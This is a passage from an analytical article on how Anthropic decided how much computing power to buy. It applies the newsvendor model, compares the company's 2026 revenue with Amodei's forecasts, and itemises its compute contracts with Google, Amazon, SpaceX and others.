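That leaves the price of compute, which Patel expects to rise as AI becomes more useful. He calculates that if one Nvidia H100 chip could do the work of a human software engineer, it should rent for more than $250,000 a year, 15 times the price in July 2026. A fifteenfold rise would cover a little over two years of the gap. But an AI company would also have to pay the higher price, except on contracts it had already signed, so much of the extra revenue would go to the chips' owners.

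The supply of compute may not keep tripling either. Patel breaks the threefold growth into 1.4x from better chips, 1.2x from new factories and 1.8x from AI chips taking over production lines that used to make chips for other devices. By the end of 2027, he expects AI chips to take up 86% of the output of one of the most advanced manufacturing processes, up from 60%. Once they take up all of it, only the first two factors remain, and compute grows about 1.7x a year. Tenfold annual revenue growth would then require a company to earn about six times as much from each unit of compute as it did the year before.

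Growth on that scale would require AI to do far more valuable work on the same chips, so the two uncertainties that Amodei kept apart are connected. If the country of geniuses arrives late, revenue will probably fall short of tenfold growth even if customers adopt every new model the day it is released.

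## The costs of buying too little or too much computing power

Nobody can predict when the technology or the revenue will arrive, so an AI company will almost certainly order the wrong amount of compute. If it orders too little, it has to turn customers away, and they may go to a competitor. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes paying Anthropic customers who faced usage limits and outages that spring. If it orders too much, it has to pay for compute without enough revenue from customers to cover the bill. How much it should order depends on which mistake costs more, and Amodei had discussed this publicly ten weeks before Patel released his interview.

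### The cone of uncertainty

On 3 December 2025, the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin interviewed Amodei at the New York Times DealBook Summit (DealBook Summit, *Anthropic Chief Executive Has A.I. Bubble 'Concerns'*). Amodei called the range of revenue Anthropic might have by the time its compute was ready a "cone of uncertainty". According to Sources' newsletter report from the summit, *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*, he did not know whether revenue would reach $20 billion or $50 billion the following year. Perez (2025), in *Anthropic CEO weighs in on AI bubble talk and risk-taking among competitors*, quotes him as saying he would be "really dumb" to assume that revenue would keep growing tenfold.

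Anthropic's revenue was then heading for $8–10 billion. Growing from $9 billion to $20 billion in a year requires monthly growth of about 7%, and reaching $50 billion requires about 15%. If growth continued at the same rate for a second year, revenue would reach $44 billion at the lower rate and $278 billion at the higher one. Because of the lead time, Amodei had to decide in 2025 how much computing power to order for a year in which revenue might vary more than sixfold.

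Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, described the same problem in a May 2026 podcast, transcribed in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*. He said that "if you buy too much compute, you go out of business," and that a company buying too little can't serve its customers or keep up with the best models. He spent 30–40% of his working time on compute.

Amodei also told Sorkin how much protection he wanted. Sources quotes him as saying that Anthropic wants to buy enough compute to be "confident even in the 10th percentile scenario", meaning the level that revenue has only a 10% chance of falling below. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO sees a looming economic risk* has a longer version of the quotation, which ends with "we think we can pay for it". Amodei was describing a test of whether Anthropic could pay its bills in a bad year. Anthropic could pass that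 test and still order much more compute than its customers would need in such a year. The shorter quotation makes it seem that Anthropic orders only the compute it would need if revenue came in that low.

The 10th percentile is better understood as a limit on the risk of Anthropic not being able to pay than as the level of demand it orders for. A company that ordered for the 10th percentile of demand would expect to run short nine times out of ten. That doesn't fit Amodei's statement in February that Anthropic had bought enough for "pretty strong upside worlds", or Rao's account, in which the company wants to be "towards the top end" of the cone. However, Perez reports that Amodei also said of the cone, "I plan for the lower side of it," which suggests the smaller order.

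### The newsvendor model

Operations researchers, who apply mathematics to business decisions, have a standard model for this kind of choice. In MIT OpenCourseWare's *Newsvendor Inventory Problem*, a newspaper seller decides each morning how many papers to buy before knowing how many people will want one. Unsold papers are worth little or nothing at the end of the day.

Let Cu be the profit the seller misses by having one paper too few, and Co the loss on one paper too many. Another paper is worth buying as long as the chance of selling it, times Cu, is at least as large as the chance of being stuck with it, times Co. The seller should therefore keep buying until the probability that the order covers all of the demand reaches

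Cu ÷ (Cu + Co)

The course notes apply this to a gift shop that orders dated silver ornaments in July. Each costs $55 and sells for $80 before Christmas or $40 in January. The shop therefore misses $25 of profit on each ornament it is short (Cu) and loses $15 on each one left over (Co), so it should order up to the 62.5th percentile of demand. Six ornaments have a 45% chance of covering demand and seven have a 75% chance, so the shop orders seven.

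If a dollar of compute earns two dollars in revenue, and unused compute is worthless, the company loses one dollar of profit for each dollar of compute it is short and one dollar for each dollar of compute it doesn't use. It should therefore buy enough to meet the 50th percentile of its demand forecast. MIT Sloan's *The Newsvendor Model* gives an example with a higher return, in which a manufacturer makes chips for $50 each and sells them for $150. It should make enough to meet the 67th percentile of demand, or about 169,000 chips when it expects to sell 150,000.

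Whenever unsold supply is worthless, the formula gives a percentile equal to the gross margin. Amodei made nearly the same point to Sorkin: "How much buffer there is in that cone is basically determined by my margins." If Dwarkesh Patel is right that Anthropic's margin rose from 40% in 2025 to more than 80% on its newest models, the best amount to order rose from the 40th percentile of demand to above the 80th.

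Amodei did not attach probabilities to the $20 billion and $50 billion he mentioned. As an illustration, suppose they were the 10th and 90th percentiles of a lognormal distribution, the usual shape for a forecast of something that grows by multiplication.

| What a dollar of compute earns | Best percentile | Revenue the order would support |
|---|---|---|
| $1.11 | 10th | $20 billion |
| $1.50 | 33rd | $27 billion |
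| $2 | 50th | $32 billion |
| $3 | 67th | $37 billion |
| $5 | 80th | $43 billion |

Buying only enough compute for the 10th percentile of demand is right for a company that makes almost no profit on its compute. For any other company, it is right only if a dollar of excess does nine times as much harm as a dollar of shortage. If each dollar spent on compute brings in two dollars of revenue, a dollar of shortage loses one dollar of profit, so a dollar of excess would have to do nine dollars of harm. The wasted dollar accounts for one of those nine, and some other harm would have to account for the remaining eight.

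The model leaves out the later effects of buying too little or too much compute. A customer who can't get through today may sign up with a competitor and stay there, which makes a shortage more expensive than one lost sale. Compute also lasts longer than a newspaper, so a growing company may use next year the capacity it doesn't need this year. But Amodei told Sorkin that old chips lose value as faster and cheaper ones come out, even though they keep working. If growth stops altogether, a company with a five-year contract pays for the same unused capacity every year.

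### When the risk of bankruptcy justifies a smaller order

A newspaper seller who loses money today can come back tomorrow. A company that goes bankrupt may also lose everything it would have earned later, and the newsvendor formula ignores this. To include it, let F be the probability that the order covers all of the demand. The company should stop buying when

(1 − F) × Cu = F × Co + V × p

where V is the value that bankruptcy would destroy and p is the increase in the probability of bankruptcy from one more dollar of compute.

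This example uses the same forecast, with compute that earns two dollars for every dollar spent. V is $380 billion, the price investors put on Anthropic in February 2026, and the company is assumed to fail if its revenue and savings don't cover the year's bills. The best amount of compute to order then depends heavily on how much of the company's savings is left after salaries and other costs.

| Savings left after other costs | Revenue the best order would support | Percentile of demand |
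|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $32 billion | 50th |
| $5 billion | $29 billion | 41st |
| None | $23 billion | 18th |
| $2 billion short | $20 billion | 9th |
| $5 billion short | $14 billion | 1st |

The risk of bankruptcy can therefore justify ordering for the 10th percentile only if a company has no savings. With $10 billion in savings, a company that orders for the 50th percentile owes about $16 billion and fails only if its revenue drops below $6 billion, which is next to impossible under this forecast. Anthropic held $20 billion at the end of 2025, so it had little reason to stop at the 10th percentile for orders of this size, though the same cash would have made no difference to the trillion-dollar order.

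The $380 billion figure for the loss from bankruptcy is probably too high. If revenue came in very low, investors would already have marked the company down, and it might survive Chapter 11. If bankruptcy destroyed only $100 billion, a company with no savings should order enough computing power for about the 30th percentile instead of the 18th.

Researchers have found similar caution in much smaller businesses. In *Managing inventory and production capacity in start-up firms*, Archibald, Possani and Thomas (2015) started from a real manufacturer whose managers thought expansion was too risky, even though they often struggled to keep up with demand. They modelled a firm that fails as soon as its capital drops below zero, and compared maximizing profit with maximizing the chance of survival. In one of their examples, a unit of capacity costs 3 per period and can earn 6, so an established firm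 would build for median demand. A start-up that wants to survive will often stay well below the most profitable level for a considerable time. An earlier paper, *Should Start-up Companies Be Cautious?*, also found that a start-up should buy components more conservatively than an established company.

The start-up in that model can pay a charge to cut its capacity when sales are poor. A company with take-or-pay contracts can't, so it has reason to be even more careful. But average demand in the model never grows, and a firm whose customers multiply every year gives up far more by staying small.

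Fear of losses doesn't always lead buyers to order less. *Reconciling Risk-Aversion Paradoxes in the Distribution-Free Newsvendor Problem* (2025) examines a buyer who doesn't know the odds of different levels of demand. More risk-averse buyers order less when the goods are expensive compared with their selling price, but they may order more when the goods are cheap. A company that earns five dollars on each dollar of compute is closer to the case of cheap goods.

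Amodei's argument is also weaker if buying too little compute can ruin a company. Rao said of buying too little and buying too much that "it's the same thing", because a company without enough compute will no longer have one of the best models. Amodei thinks a company can recover from lost sales. Timing partly supports him, since a supplier's bill comes due on a fixed date, while a company that is short of compute can try to order more. But it may not be able to get more if its competitors have already bought what is available.

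Suppliers can take on some of the risk. Amodei told Sorkin that Anthropic had done some deals in which a chip supplier invests in an AI company, which then buys the supplier's chips. The supplier pays upfront for part of a data centre, which he said costs roughly $10 billion per gigawatt over five years, and the AI company pays it back as revenue grows. He saw nothing wrong with such deals in principle, but said a company can "overextend" itself if it makes so many that it needs $200 billion a year by 2027 or 2028.

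### Profit and loss as forecasting errors

Amodei explained to Patel what a profit means in this industry using his example of a company with $150 billion of revenue and $100 billion of compute, split evenly between training and inference. The numbers are invented and leave out salaries and other costs.

The bill for computing power is $100 billion regardless of customer demand. If every $50 billion of inference supports $150 billion of revenue, the other outcomes follow from these figures.

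| Revenue | Compute used for customers | Compute left for training | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $75 billion | $25 billion | $75 billion | $25 billion loss |
| $100 billion | $33 billion | $67 billion | Zero |
| $150 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion profit |
| $200 billion | $67 billion | $33 billion | $100 billion profit |
| $300 billion | $100 billion | None | $200 billion profit |

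Amodei concluded that "profitability happens when you underestimated the amount of demand", and that a loss means the company overestimated it. On this view, an AI company can make a profit one year and a loss the next, depending on how accurately it forecast demand, rather than losing money for years while it grows and then becoming permanently profitable. He said that Anthropic could be profitable in 2026 if revenue grew fast enough.

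His numbers don't quite support the claim. A company that forecasts demand perfectly makes a $50 billion profit, and one that expects $150 billion of revenue but gets $120 billion still makes $20 billion. It loses money only if revenue is more than a third below the forecast. Amodei acknowledged a few minutes later that a company with correct predictions would be profitable every year. In his model, a company with a correct forecast makes money whenever its gross margin is higher than the share of compute it uses for training. Here the margin is 67% and the training share is 50%. If the margin were also 50%, a correct forecast would bring zero profit, and his claim would be exactly true.

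He expects margins to stay high because only a few companies can afford to build these models and their products differ. Economists call this kind of market a Cournot equilibrium, in which a small number of firms each choose how much to produce and competition doesn't push their profits to zero.

In the model, Anthropic could also pass the 10th percentile test without placing a tiny order. Revenue at the 10th percentile of the illustrative forecast is $20 billion, which would pay for $20 billion of compute. If half of that is used for inference and each dollar of inference earns three, it would support $30 billion of revenue, close to the median of $32 billion. With another $5 billion from savings, the company could buy $25 billion of compute and support $37.5 billion of revenue, slightly more than the newsvendor formula recommends at that rate. Salaries would reduce these amounts, but a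 company with good margins can keep its order small enough to survive a bad year and still have enough compute for a fairly good one.

### Research as a use for spare compute

An AI company can train models with the compute that customers don't use. In the $75 billion case, it has $75 billion of compute for training instead of $50 billion, so it can train a stronger model. In the $200 billion case, the company earns more now, but it has only $33 billion of compute for training and may have a weaker model to sell later.

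In the newsvendor model, unsold compute has a resale value if the company can use it for research. Suppose a dollar of compute earns two dollars from customers but is worth only 50 cents when used for research. The loss on each dollar of unsold compute (Co) then falls from $1 to 50 cents, and the best amount to buy rises from the 50th to the 67th percentile of forecast demand.

But the gift shop gets cash for its leftover ornaments in January, while a better model earns nothing until it is finished and customers start paying for it. In the meantime, the company still owes $100 billion and has only $75 billion of revenue. Research therefore makes excess compute less wasteful without making bankruptcy much less likely. It might help indirectly, if the new model impresses investors enough that they cover the $25 billion shortfall.

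Moving compute between the two uses requires chips that can do both. Rao said that Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia interchangeably for training, serving customers and its own staff's work, and that making this possible took years. He also said that the compute its employees use could bring in billions of dollars of revenue if it served customers instead.

Rao said that Anthropic keeps a minimum amount of computing power for developing models, even if that makes customers harder to serve. If the company in Amodei's example insisted on $40 billion for training, it could support at most $180 billion of revenue and would have to turn away the rest. The minimum may help explain why Anthropic ran short of computing power in 2026 even though, according to the S-1 figures that Kahn reports, research took about four fifths of its spending on compute and infrastructure in the first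 half of the year.

### Diminishing returns and Patel's objection

Anthropic had told investors that it planned to be profitable from 2028, and Patel asked whether it could predict this only because it was "systematically underinvesting in compute". Amodei said no. He said the 2028 date was a best guess for investors, and that a wrong forecast for the following year could change it completely.

That is a fair defence of a company whose forecasts miss in both directions. But a company that plans for the low end of its forecast range should expect to underestimate demand more often than not, and some of its profit would then come from that deliberate choice. Patel was right on this point, although the choice may still be good if overestimating demand can destroy the company.

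Patel also asked why training should get only half of the compute. If AI is improving fast and more compute speeds it up, he said, a company should spend more than half on training and accept that it won't make a profit. Amodei answered that training has logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of compute gives roughly the same improvement. Going from $25 billion to $50 billion costs $25 billion, and the next doubling costs $50 billion. If the company moved $20 billion of compute from serving customers to training, it would have 1.4 times as much training compute and get about half the benefit of a doubling. At the prices he used, it would also give up $60 billion of revenue. He thought the money might be better spent on inference or better engineers.

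Because returns are logarithmic, a company shouldn't put 5% or 95% of its compute into training, but it doesn't follow that the right share is half. At an even split, another dollar for training means three dollars less revenue, as long as customers want the capacity. That trade is good only if doubling the training compute is worth more than about $104 billion to the company. Patel said that "diminishing returns on a genius could be quite high", and someone who expects a country of geniuses within three years could easily put the value of doubling above $104 billion.

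The same arithmetic supports him on how much to buy. If doubling training compute is worth $104 billion, the last dollar spent on it brings the company three dollars of value. The company should keep ordering until it has about $150 billion of compute for training, on top of the $50 billion it uses for customers. It would then owe $200 billion a year against $150 billion of revenue, deliberately taking a $50 billion loss.

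Diminishing returns alone don't justify Amodei's caution; his case also depends on the risk of bankruptcy. The larger order pays off if investors cover the loss until the better models bring in money. But if revenue is growing tenfold a year and arrives a year late, the company takes in $15 billion and still owes $200 billion.

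## How Anthropic's growth compared with the forecast in 2026

Anthropic's revenue grew faster in 2026 than Amodei had expected, and by the spring the company was short of compute, the opposite of the problem he had warned about. By the summer it was paying extra to get more at short notice.

### Revenue against the 5x and 10x paths

Amodei's example starts with run-rate revenue of $10 billion at the beginning of 2026. Fivefold growth would bring it to $50 billion by the end of the year, and tenfold growth to $100 billion. The table compares Anthropic's run-rate revenue with steady growth at each of these rates.

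| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's run-rate | 5x path | 10x path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February | $14 billion | $12 billion | $13 billion |
| 6 April | $30 billion | $15 billion | $18 billion |
| End of May | $47 billion | $19 billion | $26 billion |
| 30 September | $71 billion | $33 billion | $56 billion |
| 31 October | $81 billion | $38 billion | $68 billion |
| 31 December | | $50 billion | $100 billion |

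The April figure comes from an Anthropic announcement, which the newsletter writer Kim quotes in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. Fortune (2026) reports that the run-rate crossed $47 billion in May. The October figure comes from the amended S-1 of 10 November. Ehsan (2026) calculates the September figure from it in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*.

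Anthropic's revenue was above both paths on every date. Its lead over the 10x path was largest in late May, at about 80%, and had shrunk to about 20% by the end of October. Anthropic needed to grow by about 11% a month in November and December to finish the year at $100 billion. It grew by 14% in October, and two more months at that rate would bring it to about $105 billion. At half that rate, it would reach about $93 billion.

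Anthropic calculates its run-rate by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding a month of subscription fees multiplied by 12. Ehsan points out that one strong month can quickly push the result up, and that revenue from usage can fall just as fast. In an April memo, OpenAI's revenue chief, Denise Dresser, called Anthropic's run-rate "inflated" and accused the company of using accounting methods that made its revenue look bigger, according to Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026). Anthropic's reported revenue for the second quarter comes to $46 billion at an annual rate, close to the $47 billion run-rate in May. The run-rate was therefore a fair guide to reported revenue, but this doesn't settle whether Anthropic counts the right things as revenue.

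Booked revenue also rose, from nearly $4.6 billion in all of 2025 to $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Even if revenue didn't grow in the fourth quarter, the total for 2026 would be about $50 billion, or 11 times the year before. By either measure, the result was at or above the top of the $20–50 billion range Amodei gave in December 2025.

Anthropic also underestimated its revenue over much shorter periods. After the first quarter ended, it told investors to expect $10.9 billion of revenue and $559 million of operating profit in the second quarter, according to the newsletter Augment Pulse. Revenue was 6% higher than forecast, and operating profit was $974 million.

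### What 80x meant

At Anthropic's developer conference on 6 May, Amodei said that the company had planned for 10x growth but had seen 80x, which he called "just crazy" and "too hard to handle". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) explains that 80x was an annualized figure for the first quarter, so the article's headline, *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter*, is wrong.

Annualizing a quarter's growth means assuming that the next three quarters repeat it. Revenue that triples every quarter grows 81-fold in a year (3 × 3 × 3 × 3), so annualized growth of 80-fold means that Anthropic's revenue had roughly tripled in one quarter. That fits the rise in its run-rate from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in early April. If it had grown 80-fold over the whole year, its run-rate would have reached $720 billion in December.

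In *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic grew by about 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. The same calculation gives very different annual rates for the two quarters.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Multiple of the previous quarter | If repeated for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | About 3x | About 80x |
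| Second | $11.6 billion | 2.44x | 36x |
| Third | $17.0 billion | 1.47x | 4.6x |

Anthropic's third-quarter pace was below the 5x growth that Amodei said would bankrupt a company that had bought compute for 10x. But his warning was about growing at 5x for a whole year or longer. Anthropic grew at roughly that pace for one quarter, after two far faster quarters, and its third-quarter revenue was still more than 12 times that of a year earlier.

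One quarter is also a poor guide because annualizing raises its growth factor to the fourth power, which magnifies small differences. Growth of 40% in a quarter becomes 3.8x a year, and 60% becomes 6.6x. A 5x pace requires growth of 49.5% a quarter, and Anthropic missed that by only about $320 million of revenue, or 2%.

A quarterly average can also hide changes within the quarter. If revenue had grown by a steady 47% throughout the summer, the run-rate at the end of September would have been about $77 billion. The actual figure was $71 billion, which suggests that growth was faster early in the quarter and had slowed further by September. Growth picked up again in October, when the monthly increase of 14% was equivalent to about 4.9x a year.

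*Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) projects Anthropic's revenue over the next four quarters at two rates of growth. The total is $193.6 billion if revenue keeps growing by 47% a quarter, but $81.7 billion if growth keeps slowing as sharply as it did between the second and third quarters. October's figures make the lower projection look too pessimistic, because annualized revenue had already reached $81 billion. Still, an investor who had only the quarterly figures could reasonably have arrived at either total, and the difference between them is larger than all the revenue Anthropic had ever earned.

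### Why growth slowed in the third quarter

Amodei had expected some slowdown in 2026, and Anthropic warns in its S-1 that it could be sharp. A percentage growth rate normally falls as a company gets bigger. But the dollar amount of revenue Anthropic added also fell, from $6.8 billion in the second quarter to $5.4 billion in the third. Cape Fear Advisors notes that this had not happened in any earlier quarter on record, so the company's size can't be the whole explanation.

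Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic's models did worse than the competition for a while. Users disliked three successive versions of its Opus model, while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Anthropic's Fable models had problems with data retention, which the company discusses in its S-1. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the third quarter for seasonal reasons. He expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter, writing in late October before Anthropic published its run-rate for that month. The October figure supports his prediction, but a rebound could come from better models or from people returning after the holidays.

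Lower prices account for part of the slowdown. Anthropic says price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Nolan suggests that Anthropic may have had to cut prices because competitors did. With the $600 million added back, quarterly growth would have been about 52%, or 5.3x a year. This overstates the effect of the cuts, since some customers probably used more because prices fell.

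A shortage of compute is a less likely cause. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose by 77% in the third quarter, much faster than its revenue. The shortage was worst in the spring, when revenue was growing fastest.

### The compute shortage

Claude's paid plans limit how much a customer can use in each five-hour period. By the spring of 2026, demand was so high that Anthropic had reduced these limits at peak hours. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) describes "aggressive rate caps" and a shift to charging for usage. Kim, who used Claude, wrote in April that it often went down because too many people were using it.

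Amodei blamed the 80x growth for the company's "difficulties with compute". He said Anthropic had planned for 10x growth, which is hard to reconcile with his statement in February that it had not bought enough compute for that. In February he may have meant only the compute that would arrive in 2027 and later. If so, Anthropic had prepared for more growth in 2026 than its reputation for caution implied, but still ran short of compute.

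Some users announced on social media that they were cancelling their subscriptions. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that they complained about Claude's performance, and that some of the problems came from three bugs in Claude Code that Anthropic took weeks to find. More compute would not have fixed those bugs. Nobody has published a count of the customers who left because of the limits.

Any revenue Anthropic lost from paying businesses was small compared with the growth. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports net revenue retention of about 900% in September, meaning that customers from a year earlier, including those who had since left, were together spending about nine times as much. More than 11,900 customers had spent at least $100,000 in the past year, up from about 950 a year before, and about 250 had spent more than $10 million. But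 retention covers only people who had become customers, so it leaves out anyone who tried Claude in April, hit a limit and signed up with OpenAI instead.

### The deal with SpaceX

On 6 May, the day Amodei spoke, Anthropic announced that it would rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis built by Elon Musk's company xAI, which had become part of SpaceX. Musk had called Anthropic "misanthropic and evil", and his company was developing a competing AI. But SpaceX offered more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 Nvidia chips within the month, while a deal that Anthropic had signed with Amazon in April was spread over ten years. The new capacity equalled about a fifth of the 1.4 gigawatts that OpenAI estimated Anthropic had in 2025.

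The same day, Anthropic announced in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that it was doubling the five-hour limits for Claude Code on its paid plans, ending the peak-hour reductions for individual subscribers, and raising limits for developers.

One analyst told Fortune that the deal might earn SpaceX $3–4 billion a year. Two weeks later, SpaceX disclosed in its prospectus a price of $1.25 billion a month, about four times that estimate, with a reduced fee in the first two months (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026). The analyst may not have known how much compute was involved. The prospectus passage that Willison (2026) quotes also covers capacity in a second data centre, Colossus II, so dividing the price by 300 megawatts would greatly overstate the price per megawatt.

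By November Anthropic was renting more computing power. Cape Fear Advisors puts the cost of two agreements with SpaceX at about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, once all the compute is available. Either company can give 90 days' notice to end the first agreement starting in January 2027, and the second starting in March, so Anthropic could be out of both by the end of May 2027. But Cape Fear Advisors points out that SpaceX could also end them before Anthropic's long-term suppliers have replacement compute ready.

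### What short-term compute cost

In the third quarter Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments, about half of its total spending on compute and infrastructure. The company says in the amended S-1 that this compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. It does not name the supplier, but SpaceX reported $5.03 billion of revenue in the same quarter from a customer that Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, so most of the money probably went to SpaceX.

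Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic 58 cents for each dollar of revenue in the third quarter, up from 48 cents in the second. The increase comes to about $1.7 billion on revenue of $17.0 billion. If the price of short-term compute explains all of it, Anthropic paid roughly 50% more for that compute than it would have under long contracts. The premium could be lower if Anthropic also used more compute for research, or higher if, as the company says, it was becoming more efficient in other ways.

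Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It attributes the loss mainly to the short-term compute and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations to charity. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The adjusted operating margin, which shows the effect of the compute more clearly because it excludes those charges and employees' stock, fell from 19% to 15%.

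The two quarters are a small test of Amodei's claim that an AI company makes a profit when it has underestimated demand. Anthropic had ordered most of its compute for the second quarter expecting slower growth. Revenue more than doubled that quarter, and the company made its first operating profit of the year. In the third quarter it had much more compute, growth slowed, and its margin fell. This is the pattern he predicted, although the high price of short-term compute would have reduced the margin even if Anthropic had forecast demand perfectly.

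### A costly mistake or the price of insurance

In April, OpenAI sent investors a memo criticizing Anthropic's "short-sightedness on compute", which it said was hurting customers. Kim obtained the memo, which had the subject line "Compute is the ballgame", and Quartz (2026) also describes it. OpenAI said that it had 1.9 gigawatts of compute in 2025 and estimated that Anthropic would have only 3–4 gigawatts by the end of 2026. A few days later, Dresser told OpenAI's staff that Anthropic had made a "strategic mistake" by not securing enough compute, and that customers were noticing slower service and unreliable access, as The Decoder reports. Kim agreed that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had probably been right to bet on more compute.

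OpenAI was right about the compute shortage, though it was not a neutral judge because it was competing with Anthropic for customers and investors. Anthropic's revenue grew at close to the rate Amodei had declined to count on. If Anthropic had ordered enough compute in 2025 for tenfold growth in 2026, it could have served more customers in the spring and avoided paying for some of the expensive compute in the summer.

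But nobody knew that in 2025. If Anthropic had expected $100 billion of revenue and ordered compute worth two thirds of that, the ratio in Amodei's example of a healthy AI company, it would have owed $67 billion a year. If revenue had then reached only $20 billion, the bottom of his range in December, that revenue and Anthropic's $20 billion of savings would together have covered about seven months of the bill. Paying an extra $1.7 billion in a quarter is cheap by comparison, at about 1% of the $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit that Anthropic had at the end of September.

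Being able to buy compute at short notice also changes how much a company should order in advance. Suppose compute that costs $1 under a long contract costs $1.50 at short notice. A company then loses 50 cents for each dollar of compute it under-orders and $1 for each dollar it over-orders. The newsvendor formula gives 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 1), so the company should order enough to meet the 33rd percentile of demand. If it had to turn customers away instead, and each dollar of compute earned two dollars of revenue, the formula would give the 50th percentile.

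Renting extra compute works only if someone has it to spare. Anthropic couldn't get enough in March and April, and it was lucky that SpaceX, a competitor, had a large data centre available. A company that relied on always finding spare capacity would also be taking a risk, especially if demand was rising across the industry and everyone needed more at once.

The cost of the lost customers is harder to judge. Kim predicted that extra compute might help OpenAI earn much more revenue than Anthropic. By August OpenAI's run-rate was just over $40 billion, less than Anthropic had reached in May, though Fortune cautions that the companies may calculate it differently. The rough patch Mowshowitz describes came later. If a lack of compute had weakened Anthropic's models, its caution would have cost it far more than $1.7 billion, but there is little sign of that, because most of its compute spending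 still went to research in the first half of the year. So far the record fits Amodei's view that a company can recover from buying too little compute.

Anthropic's growth has not made it easier to decide how much computing power to order next. Amodei gave CNBC an interview on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading (Huamani, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, 2026). *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says predicting compute demand is difficult* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that he said it was difficult to predict how much compute the company would need, and treats this as an admission that should worry investors. Amodei had been making the same point for almost a year, since Anthropic was about a ninth of the size. The company had meanwhile signed commitments of about $900.9 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure (EconoTimes, *Anthropic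 Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026).

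## What Anthropic had promised to pay by November 2026

Anthropic has committed to pay $900.9 billion for computing power under contracts that run until 2045. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), it owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after 30 September 2026 and $451.6 billion in all before the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045. In Amodei's example of an order that would bankrupt the company, Anthropic would owe a trillion dollars every year for five years. The amount it will actually have paid by the end of 2030 is about 9% of that $5 trillion.

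### What the published totals count

Between late September and mid-November, journalists published totals ranging from $475 billion to $900.9 billion. Anthropic was still signing contracts during those weeks, and reporters were also counting different things.

KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* carries a Reuters report on the draft prospectus. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, left the total blank, so reporters added up the parts. Kahn added them up in two ways, and Forlini (2026) used a third in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Anthropic filled in the total in its first amendment on 2 November, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) describes. Anthropic raised the figure eight days later in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

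| Total | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $475 billion | Future purchases from cloud providers | Kahn |
| $518 billion | Expected spending with six partners, from the draft prospectus | KSL |
| $542–567 billion | $417 billion of contracts starting in 2026 and 2027, plus $125–150 billion of capacity starting in 2028–2031 | Forlini |
| Up to $750 billion | Cloud purchases plus leases on chips | Kahn |
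| $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases, including leases that had not started and contracts signed after 30 September | EconoTimes |
| $900.9 billion | The same, updated on 10 November | EconoTimes |

Forlini writes that Anthropic signed the $417 billion of contracts on 31 December 2025, but the date is probably a mistake. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), Anthropic signed with Microsoft in November 2025, Google in March 2026 and Amazon in April. The SpaceX contracts date from May to October. If Forlini's date were right, Anthropic would have taken on the full $417 billion six weeks before Amodei explained his caution to Patel, when its run-rate revenue was only $9 billion.

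The $900.9 billion total excludes another $150–175 billion that Anthropic, in the first amendment, estimated it might pay under arrangements with no fixed price. Most of this is probably for computing capacity that uses Google's own AI chips, which suppliers would deliver between 2028 and 2031. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, estimates that this capacity would cost $125–150 billion, depending on how much arrives and at what price. If all these arrangements went ahead, the total would pass $1 trillion.

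### Suppliers and contract terms

These are the largest commitments that reporters have attributed to a supplier. The Broadcom figure comes from the draft prospectus and may have changed since.

| Supplier | Commitment | When Anthropic can get out |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion by April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
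| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion by mid-2033 | If Microsoft breaches the contract, or for capacity it has not delivered |
| Broadcom (chip leases) | $161.2 billion | Only if Broadcom defaults |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion by 2029 | With 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | If Nscale cannot find financing |
| Lambda | $34.9 billion | Now, because Lambda missed a deadline |

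The contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are take-or-pay and total $276.2 billion. Sean calculates that these minimum payments would come to about $34 billion a year if Anthropic spread them evenly over each contract's term.

In the draft prospectus, Anthropic told investors that about 80% of the $518 billion was non-cancelable or payable regardless of usage. The amounts for Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom add up to almost exactly that share. Anthropic had more freedom with the remaining fifth, which it had promised to SpaceX and the chipmaker AMD.

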